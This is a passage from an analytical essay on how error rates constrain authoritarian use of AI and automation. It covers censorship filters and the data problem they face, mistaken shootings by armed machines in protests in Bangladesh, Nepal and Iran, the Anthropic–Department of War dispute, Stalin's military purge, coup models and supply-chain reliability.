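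People in China could keep using Instagram only with a virtual private network (VPN), software that gets around the country's internet filters. One VPN app, VPN Express, rose overnight from 1,229th to sixth among iPhone downloads in China. Researchers estimated that between 8 and 16 million people kept using Instagram this way, although the estimate depends on rough assumptions about how many users tag their location.

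Once people had a VPN, they could reach everything else the government had blocked. New Twitter accounts in mainland China jumped by more than 600 percent on the day of the block. Hong Kong had no similar jump, so the protests were probably not the reason. Most of the accounts the new users first followed belonged to entertainers or athletes. Only 1 percent of the new users' first ten tweets mentioned Hong Kong politics, compared with 3 percent for existing users, but the gap had nearly closed by their second day. Views of blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia pages also rose, including pages about the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square.

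The researchers called this a gateway effect. People installed the tool to keep using a familiar app, and it also gave them access to everything else that was blocked. They did not have to be angry about censorship or interested in politics.

The block still worked on nearly half of the users, and censorship in China works on most people most of the time. Before the block, Hong Kong had about 65 times as many Twitter users per internet user as the mainland. The researchers expect a gateway effect mainly when a block is sudden and the service is hard to replace. A ruler who slowly makes a foreign app worse while a local one improves may never cause a gateway effect.

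Blocks can also hurt the economy. When Turkey blocked Instagram in August 2024, Human Rights Watch (2024) noted that small businesses depended on it. The government restored access after about a week. A block can also set off the unrest it was supposed to prevent, as Nepal's ban on social media did in September 2025.

In April 2018, Russia tried to block the messaging app Telegram, which had refused to give the security service its encryption keys. When the regulator, Roskomnadzor, began blocking the app's internet addresses, Telegram moved to others that belonged to Amazon's and Google's cloud services. Roskomnadzor then blocked more than 15 million of those addresses, which cut off online shops and other unrelated businesses. Telegram kept working for most people. Officials continued to use it, and the government ran a coronavirus channel there during the pandemic. Roskomnadzor lifted the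 ban in June 2020.

Russia has since installed equipment that can slow down one service without blocking other services' addresses. In August 2025 the authorities restricted voice calls on Telegram and WhatsApp while promoting a state-backed messenger called Max. In February 2026 they began slowing down Telegram as a whole. Pro-war bloggers objected that Russian soldiers relied on the app, and the governor of Belgorod, a border region under Ukrainian attack, worried that urgent warnings would reach people late.

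Better equipment had reduced the risk of blocking the wrong company, but it could not help the soldiers and officials, because they were using the service the state wanted to restrict.

### Censorship removes the examples that AI learns from

A model that learns to censor needs examples of what to delete. A heavily censored country has few, because people have stopped writing such things. Eddie Yang, a political scientist at Purdue University, calls this the "authoritarian data problem". In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, he argues that the more a state represses people, the worse its AI will be at censoring them.

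Yang tested this on 10 million Weibo posts from the start of the pandemic, before platforms had to censor certain posts about it, according to Pluralistic's *The surprising truth about data-driven dictatorships*. He had obtained the model that a Chinese social media company used to judge political sensitivity, and used it to score the posts. He then simulated different levels of repression, in which people kept quiet or hid their opinions, and measured how well AI trained on what remained could censor.

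The AI's accuracy fell as repression rose. It fell further in a simulated crisis, when people began to write what they really thought, because such posts were rare in its training data. Farrell (2023) explains in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* that adding more censored posts barely improved accuracy. Adding posts by Chinese-language Twitter users helped much more, because those users censored themselves less. Even with those posts, the model remained far less accurate than one trained on uncensored data, according to Pluralistic.

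A crisis is the worst time for a filter to fail. Suppose the filter in the earlier example normally misses 100 of 1,000 forbidden posts a day. In a crisis, people write 50,000 forbidden posts a day, and the filter catches only 60 percent because they contain unfamiliar slogans. It now misses 20,000 a day. A few reviewers could find 100 missed posts a day, but the state would need a large staff ready to find 20,000.

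The experiment is limited because Yang simulated both the repression and the crisis, and real people may hide their opinions in other ways. The correct answers also came from another model, so the results show how well AI could imitate the company's filter, not how well it could carry out the government's wishes. The company's filter must have worked well enough for the company to use it, even though its developers worked in a censored country.

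An incident from September 2025 fits Yang's argument. At a military parade in Beijing, a live microphone caught Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. Law (2026) reports in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* that discussion of the subject surged on Chinese platforms before the authorities suppressed it. One user's joke about immortality then disappeared from a private chat before it reached a colleague. Apparently, the filters did not flag "150 years old" as sensitive until somebody set them to do so.

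This is largely why China still employs so many human censors. Fergus Ryan of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute says in CIVICUS's *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting* that technology companies have thousands of reviewers who look for new memes and feed them back into the AI. The Open Technology Fund (2025) found that censorship in China grew from a part-time duty into full-time work over seven years, and that the popularity of video drove much of the demand. These workers are cheap to employ and mostly low-skilled, but they can quit or choose not to censor something.

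### Whether newer language models solve the problem

Yang's experiment dates from 2023 or earlier, and no one seems to have published a repeat with a recent language model. The result would probably be weaker today. Recent models are trained on uncensored text from around the world, including a great deal about subjects that are taboo in China. They can also follow a written description of what to look for, whereas older filters needed thousands of labelled examples. Yang and Roberts (2023) had already warned in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* that data from democracies is valuable for repressive AI.

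Still, scholars of Chinese censorship see obstacles. In the interview with Truex, Roberts repeats Yang's argument and adds that DeepSeek refused to analyze some Chinese legal documents or got them wrong. A state that forbids its models to discuss politics may also make them worse at recognizing political content, though it could presumably make exceptions, since the restriction is its own choice. Law points out that political talk inside China often looks very different from talk on Western platforms, which limits how much foreign data can help.

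Cao, Li and Yue (2025), in *How Automated Censorship Works in China*, examined a system that a leading Chinese internet company sells to others. They found a notable gap between its decisions and those of human censors. They think its main strength is profiling users and sorting information on a large scale, which resembles the triage that surveillance systems do. A ruler who uses it that way can tolerate the gap, because people still make the difficult decisions.

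Newer models probably help most with topics that have long been censored. Their training data covers what happened in Tiananmen Square, so they could detect an indirect reference to it that a keyword list would miss. They have less of an advantage with a new slogan or symbol, such as the blank sheets of paper that protesters held up in 2022. Human censors don't recognize these at first either, but a few of them can work out the meaning and tell the rest.

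Pan tells Truex that it is unclear whether AI models will make censorship cheaper overall, because they also produce much more text for censors to check. Some of that text will be the ruler's own propaganda, and a filter that misclassifies it as dissent will delete it.

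## Armed force against crowds

Rulers can tolerate few mistakes when they use lethal force against crowds. When an automated system shoots the wrong person at a protest, thousands of people see it and many of them are filming, whereas deleting the wrong post annoys only its author. How much each mistaken shooting hurts the ruler depends on how many people the ruler already means to kill and whether soldiers or machines do the shooting.

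Soldiers and armed police already make the errors that armed machines would make.

| Error | Example | Main harm to the ruler |
|---|---|---|
| Firing on a peaceful crowd | A guard takes a raised phone for a gun | Deaths bring more people onto the streets |
| Hitting bystanders | A bullet kills a shopkeeper closing the shutters | People who had stayed out of politics now have a grievance |
| Hitting the ruler's own side | A guard shoots a plainclothes officer in the crowd | Police and officials fear their own side's weapons |
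| Failing to stop | Shooting goes on after the crowd has fled or a commander has called a halt | A clash becomes a massacre |
| Failing to hold a position | The guards outside parliament stall or retreat | The crowd takes the building |

Failing to hold a position is a false negative. In the other four cases, someone dies whom the ruler would have spared. With a stricter decision threshold, the machines kill fewer people by mistake but let more crowds past, the same kind of tradeoff as in surveillance.

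Even a low error rate can lead to many deaths. Suppose 500 armed machines face crowds for ten days, and each decides 200 times a day whether to fire. If one in 10,000 of those million decisions leads to a wrongful killing, 100 people die. In Nepal, police killed 19 people on one day in September 2025, and the government fell the next day.

### Deaths that a ruler cannot hide or undo

The journalist Ahmad Zaidan learned he was on an American watch list only because somebody leaked the slides. By contrast, when police in Bangladesh shot the student Abu Sayed on July 16, 2024, as he stood in the road with his arms spread, people across the country soon saw the footage. A death also leaves a body and a grieving family, and people can gather again at the funeral.

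When protesters are killed, people usually know at once whom to blame, since the state has most of the guns, but rulers may still deny responsibility. Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, apologised in February 2026 for the killing of protesters the month before. That autumn he told the UN General Assembly that terrorists and the Mossad, Israel's intelligence service, were responsible, and victims' relatives contradicted him, as La Marca (2026) reports in *Massaker-Opfer in Iran*. A ruler whose machines had done the shooting could hardly blame rioters. Blaming a malfunction or a hacker would be more plausible, and might sometimes be accurate.

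Killing protesters also changes what the crowd demands, and a government cannot reverse a death as it can a ban or a lockdown. Bangladesh's students first protested against a rule reserving 30 percent of government jobs for descendants of people who fought in the 1971 war of independence. On July 21 the Supreme Court cut that share to 5 percent, which gave the students most of what they had asked for. But well over a hundred people had died by then. The students went on to demand justice for the dead and, in early August, the resignation of the prime minister, Sheikh Hasina. Nepal's government lifted its ban on social media on the evening of the shootings, but that did not satisfy the protesters either.

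### How violence changes the next day's protest

After a shooting, many people stay home out of fear, while others come out in anger. Steinert-Threlkeld, Chan and Joo (2022), in *How State and Protester Violence Affect Protest Dynamics*, measured which reaction is stronger. They collected 42.6 million tweets from periods of protest in Hong Kong, Pakistan, South Korea, Spain and Venezuela, and trained image-recognition software to find protest photos and rate state and protester violence in each from 0 to 1. They measured a protest's size by counting the faces in a city's protest photos each day. These counts are far below true attendance (the highest was 627), but they rise and fall with other estimates. The data cover 4,143 city-days in 24 cities.

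| Violence on the first day, compared with none | Size of the next day's protest |
|---|---|
| Average state violence | 17% larger |
| State violence of one standard deviation | 63% larger |
| State violence of about 0.3 | 137% larger |
| Average protester violence | 2% smaller |
| Protester violence of one standard deviation | 12% smaller |

The next day's protest was largest when state violence scored about 0.3, and became smaller as violence rose beyond that. The fitted curve is symmetrical around its peak, so violence would have to exceed about 0.6 before the next protest was smaller than it would have been after a day with no violence. A ruler whose shooting has angered people therefore has to become far more violent just to bring protests back to that size. Evidence about severe violence is thin, though, because only 77 of the 1,467 city-days with protests scored above 0.3.

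Steinert-Threlkeld and colleagues suggest two reasons for this shape. People decide whether to protest by weighing the risk, so if the police are less violent than expected, some who had stayed at home will join. Mild repression also tends to make people angry or proud, while severe repression tends to make them afraid or dejected. The researchers cite Egypt, where some early deaths in January 2011 did not stop the protests that brought down President Hosni Mubarak 18 days later. In August 2013, after milder attempts to clear supporters of another ousted president had failed, the security forces killed at least 1,000 people at two protest camps, and military rule followed.

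An accidental killing is likely to fall on the rising part of the curve, where more violence leads to larger protests. If a machine kills three people by mistake and the shooting stops, other residents have reason to be angry but little reason to expect to be killed if they go out the next day. This is an inference, because the software used to measure violence rated how violent a photo looked and could not tell whether the violence was intended.

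The study has other limits. Police may use more force when they can see that a protest is about to grow, which would make force appear to cause the growth. Controlling for the size of the first day's protest only partly deals with this. Of the five places studied, only Hong Kong scored below zero on a standard democracy index that runs from −10 to 10. The study also measures effects only one day ahead. Steinert-Threlkeld and colleagues mention earlier research in which protesters stayed away at first after severe repression, but the backlash could come much later as strikes, occupations or guerrilla attacks.

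Organisation seems to influence whether a massacre backfires. *Explaining political jiu-jitsu* (Sutton, Butcher and Svensson, 2014) examined cases worldwide between 1989 and 2011 in which governments used extreme violence against unarmed protests. When the protesters already had a campaign organisation, more people mobilised afterwards and members of the security forces were more likely to defect, but the foreign reaction was no different. Within ongoing campaigns, having independent media, online or traditional, made larger mobilisation at home and repercussions abroad more likely.

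The same mistake can therefore do a ruler much more harm in a capital with student unions and opposition newspapers than in a province where the ruler has already broken up every organisation. This may also explain why governments cut off the internet when they start shooting. Bangladesh and Iran both did so, with opposite results, so a shutdown does not guarantee that a ruler will survive the backlash.

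### Misdirected fire in Vietnam and Chechnya

The closest evidence on the effects of shooting protesters by mistake comes from two wars in which people came under fire almost at random. No one has tested those effects in an experiment.

During the Vietnam War, the United States targeted air strikes using an algorithm that rounded security scores for South Vietnamese hamlets. Rounding could give two nearly identical hamlets different scores, and American aircraft were substantially more likely to bomb the one whose score was rounded down. *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (Dell and Querubin, 2018) compared such hamlets and found that bombing increased the communist insurgents' military and political activity, weakened local government and reduced participation in non-communist civic groups.

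The rounding works like a targeting error, because the bombed hamlets had been no more hostile than the ones that narrowly escaped. In VoxEU's *Nation building through foreign intervention*, Dell and Querubin explain that bombing damaged a hamlet's security, which lowered its next quarterly score and made further bombing more likely. A system that sends armed machines wherever it detects unrest could create the same cycle in a city. If it wrongly shot someone, it could detect unrest at the angry funeral and send more machines.

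Evidence from Chechnya contradicts this. Lyall (2009), in *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?*, matched villages that Russian artillery shelled between 2000 and 2005 with similar villages that it did not shell. Afterwards, insurgent attacks were 24 percent lower in the shelled villages than in the others. Deadlier or more destructive shelling did not lead to more attacks either. Some of the shelling was close to random, because drunken soldiers did 29 percent of the shelling from Russia's main base in Chechnya, according to a passage from Lyall's paper quoted in Good Authority's *Hangover treatments*.

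The results may differ partly because Lyall compared villages, so a fighter who left a shelled village and fought elsewhere could count as a success for the shelling. They may also differ because of how much force the two armies used and how firmly they controlled the ground. Inkstick's *A Desert Called Peace Part II* describes a study by Yuri Zhukov of 35,130 incidents of government violence and 9,451 of rebel violence in Chechnya, with checks on conflicts in 71 other countries. The study suggests that a government is worst off when it uses some repression but not enough. The rebels can then still escalate, and the government has done too much harm to win people back. The protest data show the same pattern.

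The Vietnamese result probably applies to crowds better than the Chechen one. A villager who wanted revenge on the Russians had to find a weapon and join an armed group, while someone angry about a shooting in the capital only has to go out into the street. An army can also isolate a village more easily than a capital, because isolating a capital for long would stop the work that the ruler depends on. The Chechen result may hold in a remote town that soldiers have surrounded.

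Neither war says much about soldiers refusing to fire, because the gunners and pilots could not see whom they were killing.

### Bangladesh, Nepal and Iran

Three recent uprisings show how differently a mass shooting can end.

| | Bangladesh, July–August 2024 | Nepal, September 2025 | Iran, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | More than 800 to about 1,400 | 19 on the first day, more than 70 in all | 3,117 to about 36,500 |
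| Deaths per million residents | 5 to 8 | 2 to 3 | 35 to 400 |
| When most people died | Over about three weeks | Within two days | Within two days |
| What the forces did | Generals decided not to fire on civilians | The army did not fight for the government | The forces kept firing |
| Result | The prime minister fled | The prime minister resigned | The regime survived |

The lower figure for Bangladesh comes from a list compiled by the government that replaced Hasina's, and the higher from the UN human rights office, which found that security forces had shot most of the victims. The killing went on for weeks, and the crowds kept returning. Army officers told Reuters that on the night of August 4 the generals decided that soldiers would not fire on civilians to enforce a curfew. Hasina fled to India the next day.

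On September 8, police in Nepal fired at young people protesting outside parliament against corruption and the ban on social media. The home minister resigned that evening. The next day crowds burned parliament, the Supreme Court and politicians' homes, and Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli stepped down. The army took charge of security that night, after Oli had resigned. The dead included protesters shot by police and people who died in the fires.

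The Iranian protests began on December 28, 2025, after the currency collapsed. Security forces killed at least 34 protesters in the first ten days, but the protests kept spreading. On January 8 and 9, the security forces killed thousands. Amnesty International's *What happened at the protests in Iran* (2026) reports that the Revolutionary Guards, the Basij militia, the police and plainclothes agents took part, and that forces frequently aimed at heads and torsos. By January 19 the government had regained control. The killings stopped the protests only after deaths reached the thousands, as the curve from the 24 cities would predict.

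Nobody knows how many people died. The Iranian government's figure is 3,117, including about 200 members of the security forces. The US-based Human Rights Activists News Agency has confirmed 7,007 deaths and in February was reviewing another 11,744 cases. Time reported an estimate of about 30,000 for the two days alone, and the exile broadcaster Iran International reported 36,500 in total. Mai Sato, the UN's special rapporteur on Iran, said in January that more than 5,000 had died. According to Iran International (2026), she also warned that neither the official figures nor the much higher ones from civil society could be verified because of the internet shutdown. Relative to population, even the government's figure is about four times the highest figure for Bangladesh.

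New protests broke out in western Iran and at universities in February. Ali Khamenei's rule as supreme leader ended on February 28, the day the United States and Israel attacked Iran, but his son Mojtaba succeeded him and the regime survived. In late November, *Iran's Regime Expands Basij Mobilization as Labor Protests Spread* (Bolurchi, 2026) described Mojtaba Khamenei calling for fundamental change in the Basij. Bolurchi writes for an exiled opposition group that has strong reason to portray the regime as weak, but still describes it as in power.

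Iran shows that shooting unarmed people does not reliably bring a ruler down. It does not show that rulers can shoot people by mistake without losing power, because few of these deaths were errors in the sense that the ruler would have spared the victim with better information. A senior official said that the forces could kill indiscriminately, including civilians, to spread fear. The UN Fact-Finding Mission on Iran found that repression there functions as a "governing strategy" and not merely as a response to particular crises. The confirmed list of deaths includes 76 people who were not taking part in the protests, and their deaths also frightened people.

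How much an error harms a ruler therefore depends on the ruler's plans. A government that hopes to get through a protest without deaths may fall if a machine kills 19 people by mistake. A government that intends to kill thousands would hardly be affected by another 19 deaths, but it would be harmed by machines that stop firing or hit its own forces.

Deliberate killing can also fail to stop protests. The UN human rights office concluded that Bangladesh's political leaders had directed much of the violence there, but Hasina still fell. A tribunal in Dhaka sentenced her to death in absentia in November 2025. Bangladesh differed from Iran in the scale and speed of the killing, and in whether the forces continued it. The Bangladeshi students also had a network of coordinators across the universities, which fits Sutton and colleagues' finding about organisation. Nepal's young protesters, who had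 organised loosely and online, fit it less well.

Three cases are not enough to separate these explanations. Rulers who order massacres are also likely to be the ones who trust their troops, so the survival of Iran's regime does not mean that Hasina could have survived by killing more people. Her generals might have refused sooner. The behaviour of the armed forces seems to me the most important explanation, since no ruler can keep up severe violence without people or machines to carry it out.

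### How killings hurt a ruler, and what changes without troops

Killings can weaken a ruler through larger crowds, splits among the elite, foreign reaction and troops who refuse orders.

Larger crowds can overwhelm the police, as they did in Kathmandu, or stop a city from working. They also force soldiers to choose between shooting many more people and standing aside.

Even if the deaths do not shock them, ministers, officials and business leaders may abandon a ruler whom they expect to fall or whose crimes they do not want to answer for. When the Nepali home minister resigned on the evening of the shootings, everyone else in the government could see that it was in trouble.

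Foreign reaction is usually slow. In November 1991 Indonesian troops fired on mourners and protesters at a cemetery in Dili, in occupied East Timor, and a foreign cameraman filmed it. *When repression backfires* describes the massacre as devastating for the Timorese at the time, but as the start of a process that led to independence. The Timorese voted for independence eight years later. After the killings in Iran, the UN Human Rights Council voted by 25 to 7, with 14 abstentions, to extend its investigations (Center for Human Rights in Iran, *UN Human Rights Council Extends Iran Fact-Finding Mission*, 2026). Six months after the massacres, Amnesty International's *Iran* (2026) said that the authorities had faced no consequences for them. The American and Israeli attack greatly damaged the regime, but it is unclear how much the killings had to do with the attack, since Israel had already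 bombed Iran in June 2025.

Troops who refuse to act against crowds can end a ruler's power within a day. Gates, Dahl and Nygård (2016), in *Standing Idly by during the Revolution*, found that nonviolent campaigns are much more likely than violent ones to make security forces defect, and that defection substantially raises a nonviolent campaign's chances of success. Such campaigns can end quickly if the security forces defect, as in Bangladesh, or if they brutally crush the protesters, as in Iran.

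Soldiers can defect without changing sides. *Disaggregating Defection* (Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates, 2025) found that nonviolent campaigns make shirking, public criticism and the withdrawal of support more likely, while desertion and side-switching are more common in violent campaigns. Defection may also take a ruler by surprise. *Military Defection* (Dahl, 2016) found it more likely under rulers who had taken many different measures to protect themselves against coups, which may help explain why regimes that look very stable can suddenly collapse.

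A ruler who replaces all the troops with obedient machines no longer has to fear that soldiers will refuse orders after a killing. Suppose that stopping a real attacker gains the ruler 100 units and that a wrongful killing loses 200: 40 through larger crowds, 20 through elite splits, 10 through foreign reaction and 130 through the risk that troops refuse. Under the break-even rule, the system's precision must then be at least 67 percent. Without troops, the loss is 70 and the break-even precision falls to 41 percent. Larger crowds probably also do less harm when there are no soldiers for them to win over. If that loss falls from 40 to 20, the break-even precision falls to 33 percent. These numbers are invented, but replacing the troops clearly lets the ruler accept a less reliable system.

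Replacing soldiers with machines may also increase the number of errors. A soldier who can see that a crowd is peaceful may hold fire despite an order to shoot, which protects the crowd and also protects the ruler from an order based on faulty information. A machine with the same information would shoot. Replacing soldiers therefore makes each wrongful killing less damaging to the ruler and removes one safeguard against it.

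Replacing only some of the troops with machines could be the worst choice for the ruler, who would face both the machines' errors and soldiers who can disobey. Soldiers beside the machines would see them shoot harmless people, and could refuse to help or turn their weapons on the machines. An evaluator should therefore consider how many armed people the ruler still needs, as well as how accurate the machines are.

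The ruler still faces other kinds of pressure. People can strike, and machines that hold a square cannot make dockworkers unload ships. The ruler also needs ministers, financiers and the staff who run and repair the machines, and these people may wonder whether the machines will one day fire on them. Foreign governments can still impose sanctions or attack. Nobody knows whether they would react more strongly to a massacre by machines than to one by soldiers.

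Machines can also fail to hold a position because they malfunction, and a fault that stops every copy at once would leave the ruler as exposed as a mutiny would. That error and shooting the ruler's own side are both at least as damaging once the troops are gone, and probably more so, because nobody is left to step in.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the US government argued in public about whether AI was ready to replace soldiers' judgement. Anthropic had refused to let the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved. The dispute concerned a democracy's armed forces, not the shooting of protesters, but it is relevant here because the company gave different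 reasons for refusing the two uses.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because they were unreliable. He wrote that frontier AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power such weapons, and that the weapons could not be relied on to show the critical judgement of professional troops. The statement also says that they may prove critical for national defence, and that Anthropic had offered to work with the Department of War on making them more reliable, but the Department had not accepted.

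Amodei objected that mass domestic surveillance is incompatible with democratic values and that AI can assemble scattered, individually harmless data into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life. Amodei did not claim that the technology would fail, and an objection based on reliability would not have ruled out surveillance, since even an unreliable model can be useful for watching people.

The Department maintained that it should be able to use the models for any lawful purpose. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which was illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, but that it would not let a company dictate how it made operational decisions. Amodei replied that the law on surveillance had not caught up. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, so a promise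 to stay within the law would permit much of what Anthropic objected to. By Amodei's account, the Department also threatened to declare the company a "supply chain risk" and to use the Defense Production Act to force it to remove the safeguards. Amodei called these threats contradictory because they treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and Claude as essential to it.

On February 27, the day after the statement, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the Department would designate the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued in March. Later that month a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation while it considered the case.

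A supplier's refusal can partly replace a soldier's, but a government needs only one supplier to agree. Within hours of Trump's order, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Department, and said that the agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. A supplier also has to refuse in advance, in a contract, without seeing the crowd as a soldier would.

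As models become more reliable, the case against autonomous weapons based on their mistakes gets weaker, though the need for oversight, which Amodei also mentioned, remains. Better models also make mass surveillance more objectionable, because they can extract more information about everyone from the same records.

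## Loyalty checks, pay and supply within the state

Even a ruler with armed machines needs officers to direct them, mechanics to repair them and officials to collect the taxes that pay for the machines and staff. Loyalty checks screen these people, and payroll and supply provide their wages, food, fuel and ammunition. Mistakes in these tasks therefore hurt the ruler's own side, whereas a mistaken arrest in a distant village mostly hurts the person arrested.

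### Screening officers

A loyalty check is the same kind of judgment as the detention screening in Xinjiang and Turkey, but a false positive does the ruler far more damage. A state that imprisons a loyal farmer loses the farmer's work. A state that shoots a loyal general loses decades of training, and the general's colleagues, who also command troops, start to wonder who will be next. (Even the authorities in Xinjiang treated flagged officials more mildly than flagged farmers.)

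The best-documented case is Stalin's purge of the Red Army in 1937 and 1938, which affected at least 35,000 army leaders, according to *The Red Army and the Terror*. *The Anatomy of the Great Terror* (Zakharov and Sonin, 2025) uses archives and published biographies to trace the 1,864 men who received general-grade ranks in 1935 and 1936. By the end of 1939, the state had executed at least 780 of them and sent as many as 161 to labour camps. It had arrested at least 117 others but later released them without conviction, and at least 95 of those returned to the armed forces. The state therefore reversed about one in nine of these arrests, but most of the others ended in execution.

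Zakharov and Sonin then estimated how each characteristic changed an officer's chance of conviction or death in custody, holding the others constant.

| Characteristic | Change in the chance of repression (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ten years younger | +14 to +17 |
| Corps commander or higher, compared with brigade commander | +27 to +37 |
| Latvian, compared with Russian | +36 to +38 |
| Had visited Germany on official business | +13 |
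| Had served in the First Cavalry Army, whose veterans were close to Stalin | −12 |
| Had served under Marshal Tukhachevsky or his co-defendants | No clear change |

The last row matters because Mikhail Tukhachevsky, whom Stalin had shot in June 1937, was supposedly the leader of the plot. A ruler who knows one plotter should look among that person's associates, so arrests should cluster, whereas a ruler who fears a plot but knows of none does better to spread the arrests, so that no large group of connected officers survives. In the purge, an officer's fate had almost no correlation with the fates of his superiors and subordinates, although the arrest of a former commander raised his own risk somewhat. Zakharov and Sonin conclude that the purge was preventive.

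This makes it hard to say how many of the executions were errors. Stalin seems to have wanted to get rid of men who could plot, whether or not they were plotting, and those deaths were policy. But he would presumably have kept a talented general if he had known the man would never turn on him, which he had no way of knowing.

The purge also seems to have removed the better officers. Zakharov and Sonin treat youth as a sign of competence because the younger men at a given rank had usually risen faster. Of 1,107 men who were generals when Germany invaded in June 1941, about a third were promoted before the war ended, and a general ten years younger than another was about 18 percentage points more likely to be promoted. The army therefore favoured the same kind of officer in wartime that the purge had singled out.

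That is indirect evidence that the purge contributed to the 1941 defeats, and Zakharov and Sonin call it correlational. Young generals may have won promotion for their stamina. The study also doesn't compare units that had lost their commanders with those that hadn't, which would be a more direct test.

The purge shows another danger of screening by category. Some officers had attended courses and watched manoeuvres in Germany, so they probably knew the German army better than most of their colleagues. A model that treats foreign contact as suspicious would make the same mistake about every such officer and could strip an army of one kind of expertise, even if its overall error rate was low.

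### When purges provoke coups

Officers may respond to a purge by overthrowing the ruler. Sudduth (2016), in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, gives two examples. In Uganda, President Milton Obote tried to undermine his army commander, Idi Amin, who deposed him in 1971. In Pakistan, Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif dismissed the army chief, Pervez Musharraf, while he was abroad in 1999. Musharraf's supporters refused to obey the replacement, and within 17 hours the army had arrested Sharif.

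Sudduth's model explains when officers put up with a purge. Let p₁ be the chance that a coup would succeed now, p₂ the chance that it would succeed later if nobody interfered, and c the severity of the purge, which reduces the later chance to p₂/(1 + c). Officers wait as long as their later chance is at least as good as their present one, which means

c ≤ p₂/p₁ − 1.

Suppose a coup has a 20 percent chance of success now but would have a 40 percent chance next year without a purge. The ruler can then purge enough officers to halve next year's chance, and the remaining officers will still have no reason to strike early. If the chance is 40 percent in both years, even a small purge gives officers a reason to act at once. We should therefore expect rulers to purge when officers are temporarily weak, for instance just after a successful coup has shown that most of the army supports the new leader.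 Sudduth tested this on 438 leaders in 111 authoritarian countries from 1969 to 2003 and found strong support.

Other studies disagree about whether purges make rulers safer. Using data on 114 autocracies and 134 coups between 1950 and 2004, Bove and Rivera (2015), in *Elite Co-optation, Repression, and Coups in Autocracies*, found that coups became more likely as purges increased. Sudduth (2026), in *Double-Edged Swords*, reports that military purges in the past three years reduce the likelihood of a successful attempt to remove the leader by nearly 13 percent. *Military Purges and the Recurrence of Civil Conflict* adds that purges can deter unrest by showing that the regime can find and remove its enemies.

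The studies' findings differ partly because they count different things. Bove and Rivera's data include opponents outside the regime who were jailed or executed, but leave out officers who only lost their posts. Sudduth studies military purges, which are often dismissals. Bove and Rivera's result is also weaker for purges one year before a coup than for those two or three years before.

The other difficulty is that rulers choose when to purge. If they mostly purge when a coup would probably fail, the record will make purges look safer than they are. Automated screening can flag officers every week, and a ruler who acted on each flag would sometimes do so when the officers were strong. Past purges are poor evidence of how dangerous that would be. A more accurate model would not remove the danger, because officers who fear a purge can act whether or not the names on the list are right.

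### When a missed plotter is fatal

In loyalty checks, false negatives can matter to rulers at least as much as false positives. One missed plotter who commands a tank division can end a regime, and Bove and Rivera count 102 coups among the 201 autocratic breakdowns between 1950 and 2004.

Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of 2,000 senior officers are plotting. A screening system flags 8 of them and 2 percent of the loyal officers, about 40 people. The ruler values staying in power at 100,000 units, and each plotter left in place raises the chance of losing it by a tenth of a percentage point, so removing one is worth 100 units. Removing a loyal officer loses 10 units of skill. Removing everyone flagged then gains 800 units and loses about 400.

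The purge yields a net gain before counting its effect on the other officers, who have just watched 48 colleagues disappear. If their reaction raises the chance of a coup by only half a percentage point, the ruler loses another 500 units and would have done better to leave everyone alone. But if each plotter adds a full percentage point to the chance of a coup, catching eight is worth 8,000 units, and the purge benefits the ruler unless the other officers' reaction raises that chance by more than 7.6 points. A ruler who believes that a plot is real and large will therefore accept many wrongful removals, as Stalin did.

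The break-even precision depends only on the ratio of the harm from a false alarm to the harm from a missed target, so it can be the same for removing generals as for deleting posts. But removing a loyal general and keeping a disloyal one are both so harmful that the ruler loses heavily at any threshold. Using the flags only to decide whose file to read reduces the risk, as it does in surveillance of ordinary citizens, but a leaked list of suspects would warn people who have weapons.

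Purges can also corrupt the information that later checks rely on. Sudduth notes that officers who fear looking disloyal tell the leader what he wants to hear. Since 2022 Xi Jinping has removed five of the six generals on China's Central Military Commission, including Zhang Youxia, one of the few Chinese commanders with combat experience. Their successors have reason to be careful about what they write, and that caution will affect any model trained on their reports.

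A ruler who sees the damage in time can repair some of it, although he has fewer people to promote if the army's best officers are dead. Saddam Hussein routinely dismissed competent officers until he realised that he could lose power if he lost the war with Iran. He then began promoting on merit, and the Iraqi army improved quickly in 1987 and 1988.

### How errors multiply in supply

Each loyalty check is a separate judgment about one person, while a supply delivery depends on a series of steps. Before a shell reaches a gun, somebody has to forecast the need, sign a contract, pay the factory, book a truck, find fuel for it, clear the route and unload at the right depot. If every step has to succeed, the chance that the delivery arrives is the product of the chances for each step.

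| Reliability of each step | Chance that all 20 steps succeed |
|---|---|
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 98% |

For supplies to arrive 95 percent of the time, each of the twenty steps has to work about 99.7 percent of the time. A system that looks excellent in a test of one step can therefore be bad at managing supply.

The economist Michael Kremer built a theory of production on this multiplication in 1993. He named it after the O-rings, the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, although thousands of other parts had worked. In the model, each worker has a quality q between 0 and 1, the share of a product's value that survives that worker's task. Expected output is proportional to

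q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ.

Improving one step therefore helps more when the other steps are reliable, so one good AI system does little for a chaotic ministry. Suppose a ruler replaces a clerk who is right 95 percent of the time with software that is right 99 percent of the time. If the other nineteen steps each work 99 percent of the time, the share of deliveries that arrive rises by 3.3 percentage points. If they each work 95 percent of the time, it rises by only 1.5. For the same reason, a bad system does the most damage in a well-run ministry.

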